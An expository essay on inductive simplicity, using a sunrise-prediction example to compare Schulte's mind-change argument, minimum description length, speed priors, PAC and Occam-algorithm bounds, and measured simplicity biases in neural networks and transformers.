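Schulte applies the same argument to "grue". He considers a separate grue hypothesis for each date at which emeralds could switch from green to blue, just as there is an "until day X" for each X. Suppose a learner has seen five green emeralds and says that all emeralds from the tenth onwards will be blue. If the tenth is green, the learner must give up this hypothesis, and if green emeralds keep coming, it must eventually say "all green". A blue emerald could then force another change. A learner that says "all green" from the start changes its mind at most once.

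The method gives the same recommendation in Goodman's other language. Schulte (2001), in *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, points out that the argument depends only on which observations rule out which hypotheses, and that translation preserves this. For the switched sunrise record, in which the code reverses after day X, the method recommends expecting X ones and then zeros, which again means a sunrise every day.

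"Always" has the advantage because there is an "until day X" for every later date, so some of these rivals remain however long the run gets. Once the run breaks, only one hypothesis remains. Changing which hypotheses are allowed can change the recommendation, as Schulte shows with several versions of the riddle. The table restates these versions in terms of sunrises, for a learner that has to name a hypothesis from the start.

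| Hypotheses allowed | Best answer while the sun keeps rising | Most changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| "Always" and one date for a break | Either | 1 |
| "Always" and every date up to a last one | "Always" or the last date | 1 |
| "Always" and every date | "Always" | 1 |
| Every record with at most n switches between light and dark | "Always" | n |
| Every record in which a later first switch allows more further switches | No recommendation | No limit |

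In the first two rows, a learner that may withhold its opinion never has to change its mind if it waits for the last date to pass. These rows also cover the farmer who expects darkness after day 10,000. If that is the latest date anyone considers, his answer is as good by this standard as "always". The argument favors "always" over his answer only if the run might also break later.

### Chart's objection

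In a published comment on Schulte's work, David Chart constructed a riddle in which the same standard recommends "all emeralds are grue" after a sample of only green emeralds. He added hypotheses in which emeralds are green at first, then blue for a while, then green for good. Schulte accepts in his reply, *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, that the construction is "rigorous and correct".

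We can build a sunrise riddle with the same feature. Suppose everyone knows that the sun will rise every day up to day 10,000. After that, it will either keep rising every day, never rise again, or stop for a while and then resume for good, which could happen on any later day.

A learner that starts with "always" may have to switch to "dark for ever" after day 10,000, and switch again if the sun returns. One that starts with "dark for ever" changes its mind at most once. If the sun rises on day 10,001, it switches to "always" and is certainly right. If not, it keeps its answer unless the sun returns, and its next answer is then certainly right. A learner following this method would therefore keep predicting permanent darkness while it watched the sun rise for 10,000 days.

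Chart concluded that Schulte had not solved Goodman's problem, because the answer depends on which hypotheses one starts with. Schulte replied that he had addressed only how to choose among given hypotheses, which is a separate problem from deciding which hypotheses to take seriously. He had used the hypotheses from Goodman's own writings. He thinks Chart's example helps his case, because it proves that the method has no built-in preference for green.

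The reply protects Schulte's theorem, but a forecaster still has to choose the hypotheses. The sunrise riddle lets the sun return on any day but disappear on only one. If the sun may also disappear on any day, the riddle falls under the table's fourth row, and "always" is the best answer again. A defender could reasonably complain that the original riddle is lopsided, but treating all dates alike is itself an assumption that the record cannot supply. Allowing every hypothesis does not avoid the problem either. Kelly says that his argument does not support the razor when the task is to infer an arbitrary computable function, and Solomonoff's prior was meant for arbitrary computable sequences.

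### A Bayesian reply

Bayesians usually answer Kelly's charge of circularity by giving the simple and the complex theory equal priors. Kelly rejects this answer because whether the priors are equal depends on how one groups the possibilities. Given Chart's example, a Bayesian can reply that Kelly's argument also depends on a choice of possibilities, and on the question asked. Kelly accepts that simplicity is relative to the question and considers this an advantage, because a method's efficiency always depends on the problem it has to solve.

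The first section's doubter with the thinning spread changes his mind a different number of times depending on what we ask him, even though his beliefs are the same. If we ask him every day whether the run will ever break, he says yes until day 100 and then says no. If the run later broke, he would have to return to yes, making two changes in total. If we instead ask for his single most probable hypothesis, he starts with "until day 1", moves on to "until day 2", and so on up to "until day 9". On day 10 he switches to "always", and a later break would make ten changes in total.

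A Bayesian can add that the farmer needs a probability to decide how much grain to store, and Kelly's method does not provide one. A learner's prediction of "always" does not determine that probability, because the even and thinning spreads both favour "always" after 990 sunrises but give very different chances of a break the next morning.

### Which learners the argument describes

Kelly says explicitly that his argument does not imply that the simplest theory is true. He ranks methods by their worst case and counts every change of mind equally, however much harm the mistaken belief did. For example, a farmer who refuses to sow because he expects darkness after day 10,000 risks one more change of mind than his neighbours, and so does someone who idly bets on darkness after day 2.

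We would need evidence that something has selected a particular learner for few changes of mind before predicting that it will say "always". Scientists who fear having to retract a paper may fit this description. A learner scored each day by its log loss does not, because log loss depends only on the probabilities the learner gave, not on how often its favourite hypothesis changed.

A learner selected for few changes of mind might not say "always" if the selection is by average performance. Suppose it has met ten runs, of which nine broke after day 30 and one never broke. Saying "always" until refuted would have required nine changes of mind in total. Saying "until day 30", and switching to "always" if the run continued, would have required only one, although this method can require more changes in the worst case. Schulte leaves averages out of his theory because they depend on someone's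 probabilities for the possible records. A learner's history supplies actual frequencies, so selection on these ten runs would favour a learner that expects the next run to break after day 30.

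## Whether different measures of simplicity give the same prediction

Two patterns can fit the same record and then drift apart, even if neither contains a break. Suppose we record the hour of each sunrise instead of a 1, and on day d the hour is:

6 − 1.5 sin(2πd/365)

Sunrise then moves between 4:30 and 7:30 over the year. Near day 0, in spring, it comes about 93 seconds earlier each day. A straight line with the same starting time and slope, 6 − 0.0258d, stays within 5 seconds of the sine curve for ten days, so a learner with an ordinary clock could not tell which one the sunrises followed. After half a year, the line predicts sunrise near 1:17 a.m., while the sine curve predicts it back at 6:00.

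Counting adjustable numbers makes the line simpler, since it has two (a starting hour and a slope) and the sine has at least three (the average hour, the size of the swing and the length of the year). But the sine is simpler if the learner's basic vocabulary consists of cycles, as it might for someone who studies tides. The learner can then describe the sine with one cycle, while no finite number of cycles adds up to a line that falls for ever.

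The choice hardly matters for the next morning, because the two forecasts for day 11 differ by about 6 seconds. They differ by about 2 minutes on day 30 and by 4 hours and 43 minutes after half a year. A learner would have reason to drop the line within weeks because its errors would grow, whereas "until day X" would show no such errors before day X.

Muhlstein complains that attempts to make simplicity precise have produced many formalisms that "only somewhat commute". The run of ones is a convenient test of this because we can work out by hand what several of these formalisms predict.

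### Minimum description length

The principle of minimum description length (MDL) recommends the hypothesis H with the smallest total of:

bits needed to state H + bits needed to state the data once H is known

As with the farmer's two hypotheses, probabilities determine code lengths, so the second term is H's log loss on the data. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) compares the two theories that MDL draws on. Claude Shannon's theory derives code lengths from probabilities, while Kolmogorov's uses the length of the shortest program. In practice, MDL is computable because its user chooses a limited set of hypotheses and a code for stating them.

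Suppose we have a record of 1,023 sunrises and four kinds of hypothesis, so naming the kind takes 2 bits. "Always" needs nothing more. The free-frequency model also needs the number of days with a sunrise, which takes 10 bits because there are 1,024 possible counts. The order of successes and failures takes no bits because a run without failures has only one order. "Until day 1,023" needs its date, which takes about 17 bits by the rough formula we used for magic numbers. A fair coin needs no number but takes 1 bit for every day of the record.

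| Hypothesis | Bits to state it | Bits for the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Free frequency | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| "Until day 1,023" | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Fair coin | 2 | 1,023 | 1,025 |

MDL therefore chooses "always" and forecasts a sunrise with no chance of failure. To get a less absolute forecast, we can turn the lengths back into weights, halving the weight for each extra bit. "Until day 1,023" then contributes about 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a break the next morning. The free-frequency model has more weight, but it gives a failure that morning a probability of only 1 in 1,025, so it contributes about 1 in a million. Most of the doubt about the next morning comes from "until day 1,023", even though it ranks below the free-frequency model.

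Schmidhuber (2003) objects in *The New AI* that typical MDL methods require a class of models and a measure of code length, which leads to "numerous ad-hoc choices". One such choice is whether a hypothesis may refer to the length of the record. "The run ends with this record" contains no date, so if we allowed it as a fifth kind of hypothesis, it would tie with "always". Fixing the code before the data arrive rules this out, because the sentence refers to a different date each day and so is not a single hypothesis. But even a code fixed in advance can have a short word for day 1,023, as machine V had for its special date.

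The model that MDL selects for the time of sunrise changes as the record grows. Suppose each parameter takes 10 bits and the clock shows whole minutes. After ten days, the line takes at least 10 fewer bits to describe than the sine and fits about as well, so MDL selects the line. Once the line is off by several minutes, correcting it takes extra bits every day, and the sine soon gives the shorter total. The timing of the switch depends on the clock's precision and the number of bits per parameter.

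### Charging for running time

Program length does not measure how long a program runs. Schmidhuber argues that if a machine generates our observations, it probably has limited computing time. His speed prior, introduced in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), therefore assigns all the sequences that take more than t steps to compute a combined probability at most proportional to 1/t.

The construction runs all programs in phases. In phase i, each program of up to i bits gets 2^(i−L) steps, where L is its length, so each extra bit halves a program's time. Each phase has half the probability of the one before. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that a program of L bits that prints the record in t steps has a weight of 2^(−2L)/t, up to a constant factor. The paper also proposes a milder version, with a weight of 2^(−L)/t, in which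 doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit.

The speed prior's penalty for running time only slightly changes the odds between "always" and "until day X", although Schmidhuber said in a talk published by Serious Science that replacing Solomonoff's measure with the speed prior gives "different types of predictions". The "always" and "until day X" programs both have to print the same n ones, which takes each of them about n steps. "Until day X" also needs a timer to count the ones, for which Filan and colleagues allow about n log n steps.

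Ignoring constants, the timer makes the program about 13 times slower on day 10,000, which adds a penalty of less than 4 bits. Specifying the date takes about 21 bits. On the ordinary machine U from the discussion of reference machines, the odds for "always" over "until day 10,000" were 1.8 million to 1. The milder speed prior raises them to about 23 million to 1. Schmidhuber's version changes the odds more because it counts program length twice, which squares the original odds to about 3 trillion to 1 even before counting the timer's effect on speed.

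The speed prior also does little to remove magic numbers. It penalises dates that are short to describe but slow to calculate. But by day 10,000, every program that fits the observations has run for at least 10,000 steps to print the ones. Taking another 10,000 steps to calculate a date only doubles the running time, which adds one bit to the penalty.

Running time has a much larger effect on how long the record is likely to last. Under the milder version, the weight of "always" on a run of n ones is proportional to 1/n, so it halves when the run doubles. The lost half goes to outputs that stop, not to programs that print a 0. After n days, the record has about a 1/n chance of stopping before the next day and about a one-half chance of lasting another n days. These chances are close to Laplace's figures for a break in the run, although the theory doesn't use frequencies.

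In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber applies this reasoning to the universe. He predicts that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), unless its early states were much harder to compute than its later ones. He gives infinite futures a probability of zero. A forecaster who assumes there will be another morning can instead rescale the forecast, as with M. The speed prior then makes a sunrise about as certain as the universal prior does, or more so. Whether to rescale depends on whether "no more observations" counts as an outcome.

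The two versions of the speed prior differ most on irregular records. A program that prints 100 typical coin flips has to contain them, so its weight is about 2^(−100) in the milder version and 2^(−200) in Schmidhuber's, ignoring the penalty for running time. Schmidhuber therefore predicts that apparently random events, such as neutron decay, follow from a short and fast program that nobody has found. Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for the milder version that covers chance events, but they have no such proof for Schmidhuber's.

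Both versions are computable, unlike the universal prior, but the known methods for approximating them on an arbitrary record take time that grows at least exponentially. Filan and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time method can approximate either version on all records. If one could, Putnam's construction would give a quickly computable sequence that the approximation never learned, which would contradict the loss bounds.

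### Counting every program, and changing the language

Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the length of the shortest program for an object. In 2022 Nate Soares argued in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that a function can also be simple by having many programs. His cross-entropy measure counts all of a function's programs and gives longer ones less weight. Suppose one hypothesis has a single 10-bit program and another has 1,024 programs of 20 bits each. Comparing only the shortest programs favours the first by 1,024 to 1, but adding up all the weights makes the two equal, because 1,024 × 2^(−20) = 2^(−10).

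This correction hardly affects the sunrise forecast, because Solomonoff's M already adds up the weights of all programs that print the record. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (2025) starts from this sum, weighting each hypothesis by the probability that random code produces it.

The shortest program and the sum can still differ. Filan and colleagues cite a 1983 result by Péter Gács, which implies that the gap between the two, in bits, has no upper limit for records that may continue. But the gap is limited on a run of ones, because the fixed length of the program for "always" limits both measures.

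One could also keep program length as the measure of simplicity and look for a less arbitrary programming language. Lambda calculus, the subject of Abram Demski's *Lambda Calculus Prior* (2025), is a natural candidate because its programs consist only of functions applied to one another, with no built-in numbers or dates. The program for "always" should therefore be shorter than the program for "until day X" for most dates, because it doesn't have to construct a number.

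However, a language with few basic parts can still favour some dates. In the standard way of representing numbers in lambda calculus, the number n is a function that repeats another function n times, so applying 20 to 2 gives 2^20 without a separate instruction for powers. A break on day 2^20 therefore has an unusually short description.

### Occam algorithms and their bound

Statistical learning theory concerns how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them will probably also fit new ones. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a framework for this called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. Suppose the learner has a finite list H of |H| hypotheses, one of which is true, and sees m examples drawn independently from the same distribution. A hypothesis counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of examples from that distribution.

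1. A bad hypothesis fits one random example with a probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. The list contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm).
3. This chance is at most δ if the learner has enough examples:

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For 2^20 hypotheses, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.86 + 3.00 = 16.86. Dividing by ε shows that the learner needs about 1,686 examples. With a probability of at least 95%, every hypothesis that fits all of them will be wrong on at most 1% of new examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 69 examples.

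There are only about two million binary descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, so a learner that always finds a short rule is choosing from few candidates. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) explains how Anselm Blumer and three colleagues used this fact in 1987 to define an Occam algorithm. If the true rule takes ℓ bits, the algorithm must quickly find a rule that fits all m examples and takes at most ℓ^c × m^α bits, where c is at least 1 and α is at least 0 but below 1. The permitted length grows more slowly than the number of examples, so with enough examples the bound always applies.

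Blumer and colleagues' definition requires only a fairly short rule, because finding the shortest one that fits is NP-hard for some kinds of rule. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The bound applies to new draws from the same distribution, so it can't be used to predict whether a pattern will stop after a particular date. Suppose each example is a date labeled with whether the sun rose, and we draw dates at random from the first 10,000 days. The hypotheses "the sun always rises" and "the sun rises only through day 10,000" give the same label to every date we could draw. Both have zero error and satisfy the bound, but they differ on day 10,001, which has no chance of being drawn. We could include later days in the distribution, but then the record of the first 10,000 days would not be a random sample from it.

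We can also treat each day as an independent draw with a fixed chance that the sun fails to rise. If that chance were above about 1 in 3,300, a run of 10,000 sunrises would have a probability below 5%. This gives a forecast for tomorrow, but only by assuming that the chance is fixed, which is false if the sun rises only until day X. Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that most of learning theory assumes independent draws from one distribution, and that the effect of relaxing this assumption is often hard to assess.

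Later versions of the bound replace the number of hypotheses with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that a class of hypotheses can label in every possible way. The class that contains "always" and every "until day X" has a VC dimension of 1, because it can label any single date bright or dark but cannot label an earlier date dark and a later one bright. Although this class contains infinitely many hypotheses, about 8,300 random examples are enough for it at the same ε and δ, according to a bound that Keinath-Esmail and Louis quote, with logarithms taken to base 2.

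The whole class is simple by this measure, but that gives no reason to prefer one of its members. A class containing only "always" is even simpler, with a VC dimension of 0, but so is a class containing only "until day 10,000". Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends a qualified version of the razor that fits this result. This version favours simple classes of hypotheses rather than simple individual hypotheses, and its justification is relative to the class the learner has chosen.

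### The dispute over an Anti-Occam razor

The PAC bound depends on how many hypotheses the learner considers, not on how long they are. In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, Daniel Herrmann argues from this that the bound does not support the razor. He proves a similar theorem that, read the same way, would support favouring complex hypotheses. In his view, learning succeeds because the list of hypotheses grows slowly and the learner is sure to find one that is approximately correct. The second condition requires the hypotheses to be similar enough to one another, and he thinks this unstated assumption mostly explains why learning succeeds.

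Cosma Shalizi reaches a similar conclusion in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. His learner considers only rules whose serial numbers are primes up to a certain size. Most of these rules are very long programs, but the bound works because the learner considers so few rules. A random set of rules with the same density would do equally well.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an Anti-Occam learner is not properly defined, because every rule can be described at ever greater length, so no description is the most complex. Even if we allow each rule only its shortest description, there are too many complex rules to consider. With ten yes-or-no inputs, for example, there are 2^1024 possible rules, and almost all of them need long descriptions. For that many rules, with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires about 71,000 examples, although the inputs have only 1,024 possible combinations.

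A learner could consider only a few complex rules, but it would need a reason to think a good one was among them. An Occam algorithm does not need such a reason, because it always permits descriptions at least as long as the true rule's. Keinath-Esmail and Louis add that a learner can start with short descriptions and raise the length limit until the list includes the rule it needs. There is no comparable starting point among complex descriptions.

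They nevertheless agree with Herrmann that the theorem does not make short rules more credible, and cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who made this point in 1978. They defend Occam algorithms on practical grounds, because length is a convenient way to order hypotheses, and other orderings with a clear starting point could also work. In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved that for many kinds of rule, an Occam algorithm exists whenever fast learning is possible. But their result does not show that an Occam algorithm learns better than other methods.

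The reply works against the particular learner Herrmann proposed but does not refute his main argument. "The sun always rises" and "the sun rises until day 10,000" can both be on the same list of short descriptions, and a learner that picked either one would satisfy the definition of an Occam algorithm on the first 10,000 days.

### When agreement makes a forecast safer

The table compares these measures with those from earlier sections. The forecasts assume an ordinary language without a special date built in.

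| Measure or method | Forecast after a long run of ones | Hidden choice |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Sunrise, because "always" has no parameters | What counts as a parameter |
| Bayesian Occam factor | "Always" beats a free frequency but not a single "until day X" | The spread over frequencies, and which laws get a lump of probability |
| Minimum description length | Sunrise, with no doubt if we keep only the best hypothesis | The code for hypotheses and dates |
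| Universal prior | Sunrise, with more doubt on magic numbers | The reference machine |
| Speed prior | Sunrise if there is another day, but about even odds that the record lasts twice as long | The reference machine, the charge for time, and whether to rescale |
| Cross-entropy | Much the same as the universal prior | The programming language |
| Fewest changes of mind | "Always", if a break could come on any day | The hypotheses allowed and the question asked |
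| Occam algorithm | Few errors on new draws from the same distribution, and no forecast for a dated break | The distribution and the way of describing hypotheses |

Most rows favour another sunrise, but together they support it less strongly than eight separate arguments would. Parameter count, MDL and the measures based on programs all favour "always" because it needs no date, which depends on writing every sunrise as a 1. If we used the record whose code reverses after day X, they could all predict darkness on day X+1 instead. Their agreement therefore does little to protect against a bad choice of language. Schulte's argument about changes of mind still holds under this recoding, but it depends on which breaks we consider possible.

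Agreement between measures of simplicity makes a forecast safer if it holds when we change the hidden choices we cannot justify. The margin in bits shows how large a change it can withstand. On machine U, "always" is 21 bits shorter than "until day 10,000", so adding 4 bits for a timer or changing a program's length by a few bits won't reverse the order. A machine that encodes the date in 1 bit will reverse it, so a forecaster would need a reason to exclude such machines before relying on the agreement.

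Two measures can pick different hypotheses as simplest and still give nearly the same forecast for the next day, so it also helps to compare the forecasts. For day 11, the line and the sine differ by 6 seconds, which is less than most people would notice, so a forecaster can use either. For half a year ahead, the forecaster has to know which measure the learner uses. A learner whose measure treats cycles as simple will expect sunrise at 6:00, no matter how many other measures favour the line.

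## Whether neural networks extrapolate as a simplicity bias predicts

Researchers can measure a neural network's inductive bias by experiment. The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

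Large neural networks often predict new cases well, even though they often have many more weights than training examples. Such a network can fit its examples in a vast number of ways that lead to different predictions, and classical statistics suggests that it will fit chance patterns and predict badly. One proposed explanation for the networks' success is a built-in preference for simple functions.

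### The prior in random weights

An untrained network with random weights already computes some function. If we draw the weights many times, the share of draws that produce a given function is that function's prior probability. This resembles Solomonoff's scheme, with random weights in place of a random program and the network in place of the universal machine.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this prior for functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 ones and zeros, one for each combination's answer. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent any of them, and the researchers drew its weights at random 100 million times.

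They measured the complexity of each string with a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which many file compressors use. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure is easy to compute. The method reads the string from left to right and counts the new patterns. A string of 128 ones has almost nothing new after the first few symbols, while a typical string of 128 coin flips keeps producing new patterns.

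Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. A function's probability was at most about a constant times 2^(−aK), where K here is the function's Lempel-Ziv complexity and a sets how steeply the probability falls. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity.

### How strong the bias has to be

*a* depends on how widely the random weights vary, at least in networks whose units use the tanh function, which flattens out at −1 and 1. When the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs tend to give similar outputs. When the standard deviation is 8, the network is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives *a* as 1 in the ordered regime and below 1 in the chaotic one.

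Mingard and colleagues trained ordered and chaotic networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this with 1,000 sets of starting weights. When the true function was simple, the chaotic networks made many more errors on the new cases than the ordered ones. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among all functions that fit the examples did no better than chance.

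The chaotic networks failed despite a strong bias toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that they produce the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as an average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, and the bias is too weak to cancel that growth.

An idealised calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 2^K functions at each complexity K from 0 to 127, each with weight 2^(−aK). The true function has complexity 20. The learner sees 64 examples, and each wrong function has a 1 in 2^64 chance of fitting them all, as if its outputs were random.

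- If a = 1, the true function has a weight of 2^(−20). The functions at each level of complexity have a total weight of 1, so the wrong ones that fit have a combined weight of about 128 × 2^(−64), or 2^(−57). The true function leads them by about 137 billion to 1.
- If a = 1/2, the true function has a weight of 2^(−10), or about 0.001. The wrong functions that fit have a combined weight of about 2.4, most of it at the highest levels of complexity. They lead the true function by about 2,500 to 1, although it is more than 10^16 times as probable as any one function at the top level.

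Both learners rank functions by the same measure of simplicity, but only one learns the true function. "Always" had the same difficulty under the even spread.

With a = 1, a function's prior is also roughly one divided by its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. This is because about 2^K functions are simpler than a function of complexity K, so its rank is about 2^K and its prior is about 1/2^K. Mingard reports finding this pattern across many networks and proves that efficient learning requires it. If the prior falls more slowly, the learner keeps making errors, and if it falls faster, the learner cannot fit many of the more complex functions.

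### Forecasting what trained networks find

Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict which functions training would find. As in the sunrise example, every function that fits the examples has a likelihood of 1 and every other function 0. The researchers took the prior probability of each level of complexity from untrained networks and multiplied it by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit a random set of examples. For example, a function that is wrong on 10% of the inputs fits 64 examples with a probability of about 0.9^64, or 0.1%.

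The forecast matched the main features of the trained networks' behavior in both regimes and for several sizes of training set. The researchers took their measure of complexity from earlier work and fitted nothing to the trained networks. The forecast's success also supports the view that, in this small system, training mostly selects functions in proportion to their prior probability.

In larger networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, drawing the random weights from a wider distribution again gave complex functions more prior probability and led to more errors after training. The researchers could not compute the likelihoods for these networks, so they could show only that the pattern was similar.

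### One bias or a universal one

Mingard and colleagues claim that networks have a specific kind of built-in Occam's razor, and that this, together with structured data, helps explain why large networks generalise at all. They don't claim it explains why some good networks outperform others, and they expect training to add its own biases. They also suggest exploring links with the optimality of Solomonoff induction, and speculate that the networks' success in science reflects something deep about the structure of nature.

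Sterkenburg finds the measured bias interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating it as a stand-in for a universal simplicity prior. Lempel-Ziv is one compressor among many, and every predictor matches some compressor, so the network's match with Lempel-Ziv does not show that it approximates Solomonoff's ideal. Sterkenburg thinks researchers should treat the finding as a starting point and ask which kinds of data suit this bias.

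He is right that the experiment does not establish a universal bias, but it is still informative. Mingard and colleagues chose their compressor before seeing the network's preferences, so the probabilities could have been unrelated to it, whereas anyone can find a compressor that matches afterwards. They also changed the strength of the bias and found that accuracy changed with it, which is better evidence than a correlation in a single network.

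The parity function shows how much the choice of simplicity measure can matter. It returns 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. A very short program can compute it, so if program length is the measure, a network should learn it easily. Mingard studied a simplified network whose prior instead favours functions with a short disjunctive normal form, which is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "inputs 1 and 3 are on, or input 5 is off". Parity on seven inputs needs 64 conditions, each naming all seven inputs, so by this measure no function of seven inputs is more complex. Mingard treats parity as a special case that generalises badly.

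### Filling gaps and going beyond the record

In the experiment with seven inputs, the trained networks predicted the missing cases in a fixed set of 128. Forecasting the next sunrise requires predicting beyond the observed range, which can be much harder.

We can turn the same network into a sunrise forecaster by numbering the days from 0 to 127 and writing each number as seven binary digits. If the training days are a random half of the 128, each digit is 0 on some of them and 1 on others. If the training days are instead 0 to 63, the first digit is always 0. An input of 0 contributes nothing to a unit's sum, so ordinary training never changes the weights on that digit. On day 64 the digit becomes 1, and the forecast depends partly on weights that still have their random initial values.

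In an ordered network, this single change should make little difference, so the network would probably predict another sunrise, but in a chaotic network it could scramble the answer. The prediction also depends on how the dates are coded. In binary, "the sun rises until day 63" is a very simple function because the answer is the opposite of the first digit, whereas "until day 41" requires comparing several digits. A network that reads dates in binary may therefore favor certain end dates, such as day 63, because of the coding.

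Suppose the network instead receives the date as one ordinary number. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. As the date increases, such a network's output is a chain of straight segments. The chain has finitely many corners, however many units the network has, so the output follows a straight line after the last one. Training on ten years of sunrise times could make the network follow the yearly cycle closely over that period, but its output would eventually depart from it. A network of tanh units levels off at a constant instead, because each unit's curve flattens out.

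A forecaster who measures simplicity by program length would expect the cycle to continue, unlike either of these outcomes, because after ten years a formula for the cycle is much shorter than a list of corners. A designer can make a network continue the cycle by adding units that compute sines, but this builds cycles into the network from the start. In all these networks, the units determine the shape of the distant forecast, so we can work it out before training.

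### Learning a pattern from the prompt

Most language models are transformers, networks that read a sequence of symbols and predict the next one. After training, a transformer can learn a new pattern from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. It does not need the date as an input because its input is the record itself.

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transformers favour the simpler of two explanations for a prompt. It used Markov chains, which are random sequences where the chances for the next symbol depend only on the last few symbols, one in an order-1 chain and three in an order-3 chain. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain that ignores the two older symbols, so the order-3 hypothesis always fits at least as well.

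The researchers trained a transformer on sequences of 300 symbols, each from a new random chain that was equally likely to be of order 1 or order 3. On new sequences, the transformer's forecasts matched the frequencies of symbol pairs in the prompt when the chain was of order 1, and the frequencies of groups of four symbols when it was of order 3. A second transformer, trained on orders 1 and 2, also identified the right order.

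Deora and colleagues explain this with the Bayesian Occam factor. A chain of order s with V symbols has V^s × (V − 1) free parameters, and each adds a penalty of about half the logarithm of the sequence length. With a two-symbol alphabet, an order-1 chain has two parameters and an order-3 chain has eight. For a sequence 300 symbols long, the penalty is about 4.1 bits per parameter, so the six extra parameters add roughly 25 bits. If the sequence really is of order 3, the order-3 chain's advantage in fit grows by a fixed amount per symbol on average, so it eventually exceeds the extra penalty, which grows only with the logarithm of the length.

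The transformer showed a similar preference in linear regression, where it had to work out a hidden set of 20 weights from examples. In the simple tasks, half of the weights were zero. With between 10 and 19 examples, a solution using 10 weights and one using all 20 both fit the examples perfectly. On prompts from simple tasks, the transformer's predictions were much closer to those of the smaller solution.

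A third test, which used small random grammars, is closer to the choice between "always" and a free frequency. In the test sequences, every string had two letters and an end marker. The complex grammars allowed ab, ba, aa and bb with any frequencies, while the simple ones allowed only ab and ba, so they follow the law that the two letters always differ. When a prompt came from a simple grammar, the transformer's forecasts closely matched this law.

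Training on both kinds of grammar in effect gave the law a nonzero prior probability, as Haldane did. If the two kinds are equally common, and frequencies are spread uniformly as the researchers had them, the odds in favour of the law after k strings in a row with different letters are (k+2)(k+3)/6 to 1. These odds are 26 to 1 after ten strings and about 460 to 1 after fifty.

### The preference comes from the training mix

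Deora and colleagues also trained transformers on order-3 chains alone. When these networks then read an order-1 sequence, they kept using the order-3 statistics they had learned instead of switching to the simpler pair frequencies. Networks trained only on order-2 chains likewise kept to order 2, and the regression networks behaved similarly. So transformers do not automatically prefer the simpler explanation. The networks that did prefer it acquired that preference from training that included simple tasks as a separate group.

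The orders in the training mix also limited how the network handled sequences of other orders. After training on orders 1 and 3, a transformer given an order-4 sequence still based its predictions on groups of four symbols, although it needed groups of five. On order-2 sequences, it avoided the simplest statistics but did not rely strongly on the more complex ones.

One could forecast the results on orders 1 and 3 from the training mix, without fitting anything to the network. Training rewards low log loss, and a Bayesian learner whose prior is the training mix achieves the lowest average log loss. The complexity penalty follows from that prior. A forecaster who knew only that "transformers prefer simplicity" would have been wrong about the order-3 networks.

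The same reasoning applies to a run of n ones, assuming two symbols and a transformer that has learned its training mix perfectly. The run gives information only about what follows earlier ones. Under order 1, it contains n − 1 cases of a 1 following a 1, so the rule of succession puts the chance of a break at 1/(n+1). Under order 3, it contains n − 3 cases of a 1 following three ones, so the chance is 1/(n−1).

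After 300 ones, the order-1 and order-3 chains both put the chance of a 0 next at about 1 in 300, close to Laplace's figure. The Occam penalty on the order-3 chain also nearly disappears, because most of its parameters concern situations that never arise during the run. The evidence therefore favours order 1 by only about 4 to 1. This transformer would predict another 1 on each day but give "always" a probability of zero, because its training gave no weight to an unbreakable run. It could not represent "until day 300" either, since no low-order chain can count to 300.

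### A simpler pattern in an ordinary language model

Deora and colleagues also tested GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model. Each prompt listed labelled strings of five to seven bits. One labelling rule copied the first bit, and the other took the majority of three bits at chosen positions. In the ambiguous prompts, both rules fit every example but gave the final string different labels. Across 50 prompts per condition, GPT-4's answers agreed with the copying rule when the prompts were ambiguous, and agreed more with the majority rule when only that rule fit the examples.

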